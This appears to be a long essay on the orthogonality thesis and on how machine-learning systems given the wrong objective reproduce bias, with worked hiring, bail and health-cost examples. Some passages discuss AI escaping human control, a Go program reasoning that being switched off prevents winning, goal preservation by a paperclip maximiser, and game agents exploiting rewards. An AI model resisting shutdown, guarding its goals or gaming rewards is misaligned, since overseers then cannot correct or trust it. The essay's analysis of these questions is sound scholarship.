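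Philosophers disagree most about whether judging that you ought to do something motivates you to do it. Moral internalism is the view that a sincere judgment of this kind always does, at least somewhat. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, roughly 27% would hold both. Dung expects realists to be less inclined to internalism than non-realists, so the true share is probably lower.

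Even strong internalism would not settle whether choosing good goals is part of intelligence, as Dung shows with the amoralist, a person who understands moral theory perfectly well and doesn't care. She might be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice. Internalists don't deny that she could exist, but they say she isn't making a genuine moral judgement when she calls an act wrong. Likewise, if a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, internalists would conclude that it hadn't genuinely judged killing to be wrong. A realist could reply that a machine incapable of genuine moral judgement lacks an important ability and is therefore less than superintelligent. In Dung's view, though, the machine lacks the right motivation, and calling that a lack of intelligence only relabels it.

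Some critics accept that a brilliant and immoral agent is possible but think it unlikely. In a short summary of his article, Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany and most of the outstanding ones soon left and spoke out. Dung presents this as a reason why intelligence and moral insight seem connected. It is a weak reason, because many of those who left were Jewish and had lost their posts, so they didn't need unusual intelligence to see what was wrong with the regime.

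Peter Railton's version, which Dung also discusses, is more careful. Railton suggests that people learn to respond to evidence and to moral considerations through connected abilities. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths also tend to have cognitive deficits. If he is right, a very capable system might acquire moral sensitivity by default, and engineers might be unable to remove it without damaging the system's other abilities. This is compatible with the bare orthogonality thesis, which covers only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk defend this modest claim about possibility and then proceed as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) claims only that training a system to be very capable doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

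*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects an absolute separation of intelligence and values as unrealistic, because an organism learns what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence includes values from the start. This is plausible for animals, but those values may not be good ones. The managers who made the biased decisions in a firm's old records also had evolved intelligence. A machine also doesn't have to acquire intelligence the way animals did, as Pinker said about the urge to dominate.

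### Reasoning with other people

Pinker argues that reasoning improves goals. Someone whose interests depend on how others treat her has to persuade them to take those interests into account. She can't argue that only her interests count because she is herself, since anyone else could say the same just as validly. She must offer a principle that she would also accept from them, such as the Golden Rule.

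The argument is consistent with Hume because it starts from a wish to persuade others, but that starting point limits its force against bias. Employers who kept women out for generations had to justify themselves mainly to other men, and they could reason quite fairly with one another while ignoring everybody else. A rejected applicant usually has no way to make the firm answer her. The hiring system depends on nobody's goodwill and has no one to persuade, so the pressure towards impartiality falls on its owners, and only to the extent that the people it rejects can demand reasons from them.

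### Making a vague goal specific

Other philosophers, including Aurel Kolnai in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) and Henry Richardson in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), have argued that reasoning helps determine the goal itself, since people seldom start with a precise one. They want a good education for their children or a fair workplace, and much of their thinking goes into deciding what that would be. This is close to the reading of Aristotle that says deliberation includes working out what a goal consists of. For Richardson, a person makes a goal specific by fitting it to her other goals, which she may also revise in the process.

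"Overcome past inequities" is a goal of this kind. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, 20 of them women, in a field where 40% of applicants are women. Over the next five years it will hire 50 more people, and nobody will leave. If the goal means hiring women in proportion to applicants, the firm will hire 20 women, bringing the total to 40 of 150 employees, or about 27%. If it means that women should make up 40% of the staff after five years, the firm will need 60 women, so 40 of the 50 new hires must be women. Both are recognisable versions of the same goal. Working out how much they differ takes reasoning, and the managers might well change their minds about what they want once they see the figures.

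So a system can need intelligence to find out what its own goal amounts to. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* makes a narrow version of this claim. People will probably give an AI goals that refer to a property of the world without spelling it out, and the AI can achieve them only by finding out what that property is. This doesn't conflict with the orthogonality thesis, because the AI keeps the goal it was given and forms accurate beliefs about it. Kolnai and Richardson go further and hold that the reasoning partly creates the end. In the hiring example, the facts and the arithmetic rule out some versions of the goal as unworkable, but they don't decide between 20 women and 40.

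The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* takes the most radical position, that rational people have no final goals. It argues that they instead take part in practices, such as medicine or scholarship, which have their own standards of good work and develop those standards over time. This may well describe people better than a utility function does. But a trained hiring system does have an objective, because its engineers wrote one down, and that objective can be wrong even if the system's owners never had anything so definite in mind. An experienced recruiter can also revise her idea of a good colleague as she meets new people, which the system cannot do.

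### Two notions of intelligence

The recruiter has an ability that Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, regard as part of general intelligence. They examined the standard argument that superintelligent AI endangers humanity, which combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. They think both premises are true, but for different senses of "intelligence", so the conclusion doesn't follow. An AI that escapes control would need more of the general intelligence that humans have, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving a given goal.

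Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier may be resourceful in carrying out his orders, but he doesn't ask whether they are right. The general has to keep deciding what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program. To become dangerous, it would have to think about things outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. They ask why a program that can think about that couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

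Häggström replies that an agent that cares only about Go could consider the idea that something else matters more, but would conclude that it was false, because to this agent "matters more" means "leads to more wins". More intelligence would make the agent less likely to accept a false statement, as it does for people. The agent would also judge any alternative goal by its present one, because it has no other standard. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips, when considering a switch to protecting ecosystems, will compare how many paperclips each goal would yield, and will usually keep the goal it has. It might switch if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did.

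This answers Müller and Cannon only if an agent can have one fixed final goal that governs all its thinking, including its thinking about goals. Häggström concedes that his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that such goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes a related claim. Many writers hold that a rational agent will tend to protect its goals, since it would achieve less of what it wants now if it came to want something else. According to this paper, an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because the old goal is no longer its own. If that is right, an agent can be skilled at achieving goals without being obliged to keep them. But an agent that is free to drop its goal has no more reason to adopt a good one than a bad one.

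The physicist David Deutsch thinks that a truly creative machine would have to be able to change its values. He and Pinker argued about this in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch said that nobody asked in 1900 how to generate plenty of electricity by 2000 would have guessed that uranium was part of the answer, so a machine confined to the ideas of 1900 would never have found it. Pinker agreed that a creative machine would need no limits on its knowledge, but asked why it would need none on its goals. Deutsch answered that it would have to choose between lines of research, which requires values that it can revise. But a machine can switch from steam to solar power and still have generating electricity as its only goal. Deutsch mostly described a change of means, so Pinker was right to press him, although Pinker was relying on a separation between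 intelligence and goals that he had blurred when arguing with Russell.

Present systems are much more like the soldier than the general. In reinforcement learning, as Dung describes it, engineers specify a reward and train the system to get better at collecting it, and they can get systems to do very well on almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because that scored points. Dung leaves open whether the abilities of a superintelligence could also come from almost any reward, or whether wide-ranging real-world tasks would narrow the choice. A system that fits a formula to hiring records is even simpler, and its training never compares its objective with another.

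*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) calls the pursuit of a goal intelligence and the questioning of a goal wisdom, and proposes a separate layer of an AI system to do the questioning. Müller and Cannon would call both intelligence. In either vocabulary, a hiring system that copies past decisions is good at pursuing its goal but does not question it. Someone who calls the system unintelligent for that reason is using the wider sense of the word, and making it better at prediction would not give it the ability to question its goal.

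### The designers' competence

In today's hiring systems, people do the general's job, so their competence is in question as well as the machine's. Pinker came close to saying this when he told Russell that the disaster scenarios require "idiocy on the part of the designers" as well as the machine, which he thought made the scenarios not credible. Russell replied that Yann LeCun of Facebook had told him only extremely stupid people would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about click-through, the practice of choosing what users see by how likely they are to click on it, LeCun said Facebook had stopped using it years ago because it was the incorrect objective.

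Nobody would call Facebook's engineers stupid, and their system was good at getting clicks. If LeCun was right about the objective, their mistake was a false belief about clicks, which led them to choose the wrong means, as in Hume's case. So both diagnoses can be true of the same biased system. It may have the wrong goal because its designers lacked the competence to choose a better one, as when the designers of a hospital's software use the cost of care as a measure of illness. Pinker's sentence rules out a lack of intelligence in the system, but not in the "we" who gave the system its goal.

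Not every wrong objective comes from a mistake, however. Russell mentioned the inventor Danny Hillis, who compares the fossil fuel industry to an AI system that pursues a badly designed objective, such as quarterly profits, and has outwitted everyone else. Pinker preferred a simpler explanation, that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. In his view, the companies knew what they wanted and got it. A biased hiring system can also result from either a mistake or a deliberate choice. Suppose its owners learn that the review scores it targets are a poor guide to good work because managers have been marking women down. If they then change the target, their earlier choice was probably an error. If they keep it because the system saves money and few applicants complain, they are competent people with an objectionable goal, and more expertise would only make them better at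 pursuing it.

Russell proposes giving part of the designers' job to the machine, which would be uncertain about what people want and have to keep learning it, instead of taking a written objective as final. A wrong idea of the goal would then be partly a failure of capability, because finding out what people want would be part of the machine's task. Russell admits that this is difficult because people's preferences can change, and the machine's own actions will help to change them. A hiring system of this kind would also have to learn from somebody, and the employer, the managers and the rejected applicants would not all want the same thing.

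## How a system trained on past decisions reproduces them

Pinker had in mind a system that learns from people's past decisions and copies the old proportions of women and minorities. A firm may have no good measure of how well its employees work, but it nearly always has a record of whom it hired. An engineer can label each past application "yes" if the firm hired the applicant and "no" if it rejected them, then train a model to predict the label from the application.

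Training rewards a model for matching past decisions, whether or not they were right. If a manager turned down a good applicant because she was a woman, her label is "no", and a model that answers "yes" is penalized as much as if it had recommended someone useless. The stated objective is agreement with the managers, so their prejudice becomes part of the correct answer. In *Conscientious Classification*, a guide for data scientists, d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019) call this "discrimination-in, discrimination-out" and add that with unlimited data and computing power, the classifier would be "a perfect mirror" of the process that generated the data. That comparison is only partly right, as a small example shows.

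### A worked example

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B applied to a firm, and 200 in each group were qualified. The managers hired 160 of the qualified applicants from group A, 80 of the qualified applicants from group B, and nobody unqualified. A qualified applicant therefore had an 80% chance of being hired if they were from group A and a 40% chance if they were from group B.

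An engineer trains a model on these records to predict the managers' decisions from each applicant's group and whether she is qualified. Training counts all mistakes equally, so the model predicts the more common decision for each kind of applicant. The managers hired 80% of qualified A's, 40% of qualified B's and no unqualified applicants, so the model predicts yes for qualified A's and no for everyone else. If the firm follows these predictions, it hires all 200 qualified A's and no B's.

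The model does well by its stated objective. Its decisions match the managers' for 160 of the qualified A's, the 120 qualified B's they rejected, and all 600 unqualified applicants. That is 880 out of 1,000, or 88%, and no other rule that uses only those two facts matches more often. But the model rejects 200 qualified B's, so it is right about who is qualified for only 800 applicants, or 80%. It is therefore worse at choosing staff than the managers, who were right about 840.

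If the engineer deletes the group column, qualification is the model's only input. The managers hired most of the qualified applicants (240 of 400, or 60%), so the model selects all 400. A firm with only 240 posts could draw lots among them and would hire about 120 from each group. This model matches only 84% of the past decisions, but it selects every qualified applicant and no unqualified ones.

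Anyone who picks the model that better predicts the managers' decisions will pick the one that excludes group B. Training also produces that model whenever the group column is available, because using the column reduces mistakes on the records from 160 to 120. Pinker's diagnosis fits this case well, because the model already predicts those decisions as accurately as its information allows.

### Copying the past and exaggerating it

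The managers hired two A's for every B, but the model hires no B's. Its probabilities of 80% and 40% accurately describe what the managers did, but using a cut-off to turn them into decisions exaggerates the difference.

If the firm instead hired each applicant by lottery, with her predicted probability as her chance of winning, it would hire 160 A's and 80 B's on average, as before. It would match fewer of the managers' individual decisions, about 84%, because the lottery would often choose different people. Few firms would want to use a lottery, because they would have to explain to two applicants with identical files why only one got the job. If the firm instead ranked applicants by score and filled the same 240 posts from the top, it would hire all 200 qualified A's and 40 B's. The ratio of A's to B's hired would rise from two to one to five to one, even though the number of posts stayed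 the same.

A cut-off widens the gap between two groups when it falls between their probabilities, and closes the gap when both are on the same side of it. If the managers had hired 110 of the qualified B's instead of 80, a qualified B would have had a 55% chance of being hired, and the model would have selected every qualified applicant in both groups. The managers would still have been prejudiced, but the model's decisions would not have shown it.

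The exaggeration also has a different cause from the original disparity. Suppose the applications contained whatever led the managers to hire some qualified applicants and not others. A model that could use this information would match all 1,000 decisions and hire 160 A's and 80 B's. So the prejudice in the labels accounts for the two-to-one ratio, and the rest of the disparity comes from the model's inability to tell *which* B's the managers would have hired. Pinker's remark leaves out this limit on capability. A model that imitated the managers better would do less harm to group B, though it would still hire half as many B's as A's.

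### Why deleting the group variable often fails

Deleting the group column worked perfectly in the example because the only other fact in the file was qualification. Real applications contain many facts, some of them closely related to group membership.

Suppose 90% of the A's live north of a river, 90% of the B's live south of it, and the managers ignored where applicants lived. Of the 200 qualified applicants in the north, 180 are A's and 20 are B's, and the managers hired 152, or 76%. Of the 200 in the south, 20 are A's and 180 are B's, and the managers hired 88, or 44%. A model given addresses but not groups will therefore select the qualified northerners, 180 A's and 20 B's, and reject the southerners.

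| How the firm chooses | A's hired | B's hired | Matches past decisions | Matches true qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 160 | 80 | 100% | 84% |
| Model with group, cut-off | 200 | 0 | 88% | 80% |
| Model with group, lottery (average) | 160 | 80 | 84% | 84% |
| Model without group, cut-off | 200 | 200 | 84% | 100% |
| Model with address but not group, cut-off | 180 | 20 | 86.4% | 80% |

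Computer scientists call it redundant encoding when other columns in a dataset repeat what a deleted column contained. d'Alessandro and colleagues call the result the redlining effect, after the practice of refusing people loans because of their postal code. They warn that the more columns a dataset has, the harder it is to keep group membership out.

Weak clues can also add up. If only 70% of each group lived on its usual side of the river, address alone would not change the model's decisions, because the managers would still have accepted 52% of qualified southerners. But with three independent clues of that strength, the model would reject everyone for whom all three pointed to group B, including about 69 of the 200 qualified B's and about 5 of the qualified A's.

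Deleting the column also makes the problem harder to find. An auditor can test a model by changing only an applicant's group and checking whether the answer changes. Any model without a group column passes that test, including the one that hires nine A's for every B. To discover that ratio, the firm needs to know who belongs to which group. d'Alessandro and colleagues call this a paradox for American firms, because using such information exposes them to legal risk, but not having it makes discrimination harder to detect and avoid.

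### The admissions program at St George's

In the best-known early case of this kind, Dr Franglen of St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program, without machine learning, to reduce the work of choosing which applicants to interview. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, describes how he built it. He carefully studied how the admissions staff made their choices and modified the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

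The national application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from an applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and members of racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law, found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race.

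The program's stated objective was to agree with the panel, and it did this very well. Franglen also hoped to remove inconsistencies in how staff handled applications. Applying the panel's average preferences to everyone does remove those inconsistencies, but it also removes any chance that a lenient or inattentive reader will let through someone the panel usually rejects.

Lowry and Macpherson write that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". The correlation doesn't quite establish this. In the hiring example, a model that matches 88% of the managers' decisions excludes everyone in a group that the managers had only disfavoured. To tell whether the St George's program copied the panel's prejudice or exaggerated it, we would need to compare how often each rejected the same kinds of applicant, and the editorial doesn't include those figures.

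The school's results had looked good to outsiders. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. The discrimination came to light because two of the school's senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the commission in December 1986. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and those who knew had not reported the bias. The commission recommended that the application form ask about racial origin, because the proportion of minority students is hard to interpret without the proportion among applicants.

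### Amazon's abandoned hiring tool

Amazon's recruiting tool, the example Russell gave on the podcast, is a less clear-cut case. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report (Dastin, 2018), is based on anonymous accounts from five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, to score applicants from one to five stars. The models recognised about 50,000 terms and learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men.

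By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system treated men and women differently for software and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as writing particular kinds of code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

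Amazon's engineers edited the programs to treat the offending terms neutrally, but Dastin's sources said the models might still sort people in other discriminatory ways. This is redundant encoding on a large scale, and nobody can go through 50,000 terms and decide which carry information about sex. By early 2017 the company had disbanded the team.

Dastin's report also contains evidence that the tool performed poorly, although people often cite it as a system that learned its employer's preferences too well. The models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were almost random. Dastin doesn't specify whether they were trained to predict past hiring decisions or something else. The tool seems to have been both bad at finding engineers and biased against women, so the St George's case better isolates the mechanism Pinker described. The Amazon tool's practical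 effect is also uncertain, because Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### Inconsistent decisions in the past

In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that a tool that looks for résumés resembling those in its training data is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the demographics of the existing workforce. That claim is too strong for every system trained on hiring records. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment in which a large company trained a model on its past records to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews. The model then overrode the company's recruiters in randomly chosen cases.

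Applicants whom the model selected but the recruiters would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass a double-blind interview and receive an offer than applicants whom both selected. The model also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious colleges. The study covers only one company and one kind of job, but random assignment makes it much better evidence about the effect of replacing recruiters than anything known about Amazon or St George's.

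Cowgill attributes the result to inconsistency in the recruiters' past choices. In his theoretical model, a recruiter can interview only one of two candidates each time. The recruiter is prejudiced against the stronger candidate, but mood and other chance factors sometimes lead him to interview her anyway. The file records only who received an offer, so a candidate he never interviewed looks the same as one who failed the interview.

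Suppose a recruiter is prejudiced against the stronger of two types of candidate, which passes 60% of interviews while the weaker type passes 30%. If he chooses the stronger type in 40 rounds out of 100, that type will receive about 24 offers and the other 18, and a model trained on these records will favour the stronger type. If he chooses the stronger type in only 20 rounds, it will receive about 12 offers and the other 24, and the model will reproduce his prejudice. The rounds in which he goes against his prejudice provide evidence about the stronger type, but they must be frequent enough for the model to favour it.

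The result also depends on the label. A model trained to predict whom he *interviewed* would favour the weaker candidate in both cases, because he interviewed that type more often in both. Cowgill thinks algorithms of this kind will more plausibly reduce bias than eliminate it, since eliminating it requires extreme conditions.

He also found that a model's internal weights are a poor guide to its effects. A model may mark down inexperienced applicants and still help them if the recruiters it replaces mark them down more. So the discovery that Amazon's tool penalised the word "women's" doesn't show whether women would have done worse with the tool than with Amazon's recruiters.

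### Predicting defendants instead of copying judges

Designers can avoid much of this by training a system on what people went on to do instead of on what somebody decided about them. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues did this for bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017). After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court, so the goal is unusually clear. The researchers chose bail partly for this reason. When sentencing, a judge must also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse, so a better forecast of reoffending would not show that she had sentenced anyone wrongly.

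"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" uses records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a model to predict who would miss a court date, using the ages, current charges and criminal records, but not the race, of defendants whom judges had released. Then they tested it on cases it hadn't seen. For the riskiest 1% of defendants, the model predicted a 62.6% chance of failing to appear. Judges released nearly half of these people, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

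Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated what would happen if courts released defendants strictly in order of predicted risk. With the same number of people in jail, failures to appear would fall by 24.7%. With the same number of failures, the share of defendants in jail would fall from 26.4% to 15.4%, a drop of 42%. In a national dataset of felony defendants, where the model predicted either re-arrest or failure to appear, the corresponding reductions were 18.8% and 24.5%. All these estimates are based on the assumption that judges would follow every recommendation.

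The simulation also requires knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody observed. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this problem partly by comparing judges. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of their defendants. The next fifth detained an additional 6.6% of all defendants and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear.

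The researchers started with the defendants whom the lenient judges had released, whose behaviour is all on record, and removed those the model ranked as riskiest. They had to detain only an additional 2.8% to get the same 9.9% reduction. This comparison requires no guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved, because it only moves defendants from released to detained.

Releasing defendants in order of risk also means freeing some whom judges had jailed. The researchers assumed these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Their estimates could be badly wrong if judges had seen something important that the records omit. In their hypothetical example, judges never release young defendants with gang tattoos, such tattoos predict trouble, and the records don't mention them. The model would then treat all young defendants as if they were as safe as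 the ones without tattoos. So the researchers also tried the worst possible assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to fail to appear. The estimated gains shrank to about 14% fewer failures to appear or about 19% fewer people in jail, which is still substantial.

They trained another model to predict the judges' decisions, much as Franglen had imitated his panel, and it outperformed the judges. Matching the 9.9% reduction with this model would have required detaining an additional 4.7% of defendants, whereas the judges had detained an additional 6.6%. Imitation helped because many of the judges' errors were erratic, perhaps reactions to a defendant's appearance or to the judge's own mood, and a model of their usual behaviour leaves these out.

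But a model that imitated the judges achieved only about half the improvement of one that predicted the defendants' behavior. The two models used the same kind of information and differed mainly in their target, so the other half is a rough measure of how much is lost by giving a system the wrong objective. Imitation tends to cancel out erratic errors, but it keeps errors that always go the same way. In the hiring example, the cut-off corrected the managers' occasional rejections of qualified A's but rejected every qualified B.

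Giving the model a better target than the judges' decisions did not by itself reduce the racial disparity in jail, even though the model left out race. Black and Hispanic defendants made up about 82% of the people arrested, 88.9% of those whom judges jailed, and 90.1% of those whom the model would have jailed at the same release rate. Kleinberg and colleagues consider the difference between the last two figures very small given the sampling error.

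The minority share fell only when the researchers explicitly required it. They ranked defendants of each race separately and capped the number of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail at the judges' level, which kept almost all of the reduction in failures to appear. They could also hold each group's share of the jail population to its share of all defendants and still have fewer failures than the judges. This fits the conditional part of Pinker's remark, since the system's only goal was to predict court attendance and nobody had included reducing inequality in that goal. To enforce the caps, however, a court would need to know each defendant's race, which the researchers had kept out of the model's inputs.

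## What happens when the measured target differs from the intended one

The bail model that predicted defendants' behaviour could be trained on that behaviour directly, because courts record whether a released defendant turns up. Records of illness and crime are less complete, so engineers train systems on a proxy, such as the cost of a patient's care or the number of arrests. If the gap between the proxy and the real quantity is systematically larger for one group than another, the result is label bias. A system with label bias can treat groups unequally even if it predicts the proxy perfectly and never copies anyone's past decisions.

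### An algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating care. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools.

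Ideally the algorithm would predict how much the program would help each patient. That is hard to estimate, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The manufacturer then substituted spending for need and trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The algorithm's inputs were the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race.

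Companies usually keep such systems secret, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, predictions and objective, as well as data on what later happened to the patients. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified for the program patients above the 97th percentile of risk, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

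Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier studies, the difference in blood pressure would imply a 7.6% difference in death rates, and the difference in long-term blood sugar a 30% difference.

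The algorithm had no comparable bias in predicting costs. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 the following year and White patients had costs of $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The bias on health arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

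They suggest two main reasons for the lower spending. Even with insurance, poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor because of distance, transport, work or child care. Race may also affect care directly, through doctors' prejudices or patients' distrust. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors and found that those with Black doctors accepted noticeably more preventive care.

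### How many more patients would have qualified

The study's best-known result, from a simulation, is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and gave the Black patient the place if she had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

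The simulation measures the size of the disparity, but it overstates what a better algorithm would achieve. It uses patients' actual illnesses during the year, which can't be known in advance. The swaps also go only one way, so a sick White patient whose score fell below the threshold stays out.

A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models used the same inputs and training method but predicted different labels: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

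| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The models differ much less on the usual measures of performance. A buyer who checked only whether the cost model found patients with high avoidable costs would have seen 18.7%, against 18.2% for the chronic-conditions model, and would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

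Doctors did little to correct the algorithm. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. By the study's test, that difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of risk would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its national dataset of 3,695,943 patients. In that dataset, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams kept the sample, inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. At the time of publication, the teams were developing a better label together for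 a future version, and the researchers were not being paid for this work.

This is strong evidence for Pinker's diagnosis in one important case. The system already predicted its target about equally well for both groups, and changing the target removed most of the disparity without a better learning method or additional inputs. *No computation without representation* (Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara, 2020) also classifies the case as a mis-specified objective.

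The choice of costs was not clearly foolish or indifferent. Sicker patients cost more on average, insurers record costs carefully, and one purpose of the programs is to save money. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar tools. But costs were an imperfect target even for someone who cared only about savings. The programs work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on things like primary care, so avoidable costs would have been a better target. Kuhlman and colleagues argue that more diverse teams would be better at noticing such problems. This is plausible, since people who have had trouble getting care know that low spending can hide serious illness, but they support it with examples rather than a comparison of teams.

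### Why predicting costs better can make things worse

Suppose a patient's cost equals her need multiplied by her access to care. Access is 1.0 for everyone in group A and 0.7 for everyone in group B. A hospital admits patients to its program if their predicted cost is at least 8. Even with perfect predictions, a patient from group A gets in with a need of at least 8, but a patient from group B must have a need of at least 8 ÷ 0.7, or about 11.4.

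Now suppose each group has ten patients at every whole-number level of need from 1 to 15. A fairly crude model can measure each patient's need but not her access, so it applies the average access of 0.85 to everyone. It predicts a cost of 8.5 for a patient with a need of 10 and 7.65 for one with a need of 9. The hospital therefore admits the 120 sickest patients, 60 from each group, all with a need of 10 or more.

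A more capable model also infers each patient's access, perhaps from past spending or address, and predicts every cost correctly. The hospital again admits 120 patients, but now 80 are from group A and 40 from group B. Compared with its admissions under the cruder model, the hospital admits 20 more patients from group A, with needs of 8 or 9, and turns away 20 from group B with needs of 10 or 11.

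| What the model can work out | A's admitted | B's admitted | Total cost of those admitted | Total need of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (120 places by lottery, on average) | 60 | 60 | 816 | 960 |
| Illness only | 60 | 60 | 1,275 | 1,500 |
| Illness and access | 80 | 40 | 1,298 | 1,460 |

Greater capability helps at first because illness affects both cost and need. Once the model has learned everything about illness, it can predict costs better only by learning about access to care, which affects cost but not need. This last improvement raises the model's score on the stated objective by about 2% but makes its choices worse by the intended one. If the hospital trained the same model to predict patients' need instead, information about access would not improve its predictions.

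### When more data does harm

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) showed in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that giving a model all the available information can fail when the label is a proxy. Engineers often do this on the theory that useful data will improve the model's predictions and useless data will do no harm.

Their main example is a tool that predicts arrests because nobody can observe offending directly. Suppose two people have two past arrests each. One lives where the police catch half of all offences and the other where they catch a fifth, so the first has probably committed 4 offences and the second 10. If the average is 6 and people tend to move halfway towards it, the first will later commit 5 offences and the second 8. But the first can expect 2.5 arrests and the second only 1.6. A model that knows only their arrest records gives them the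 same score. If it also knows where they live, it predicts their arrests better but ranks the first as the higher risk, even though the second will commit more offences.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general result. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y*′ the proxy, *X* the information the model already has and *Z* the information somebody proposes to add. The simple prediction *S* is the average value of *Y*′ among people with the same *X*. The complex prediction *C* is the average among people with the same *X* and the same *Z*. Then:

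if Cov(*C*, *Y* | *X*) ≤ 0, the average of (*S* − *Y*)² is no greater than the average of (*C* − *Y*)².

The condition means that, among people with the same *X*, those with higher complex predictions do not tend to have higher true outcomes. This matters because the squared error expands to *C*² − 2*CY* + *Y*². Adding *Z* gives different predictions to people who used to share one, which raises the average of *C*², because the average square of numbers that differ is larger than the square of their average. The −2*CY* term can offset this increase only if *C* tends to be higher where *Y* is higher.

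In the hospital example, all patients with the same level of illness have the same need, so the covariance is zero and information about access only spreads out the predictions. The cruder model's predictions are 15% below every patient's need. The better cost predictor is exactly right for group A and 30% too low for group B, so its average squared error is twice the cruder model's.

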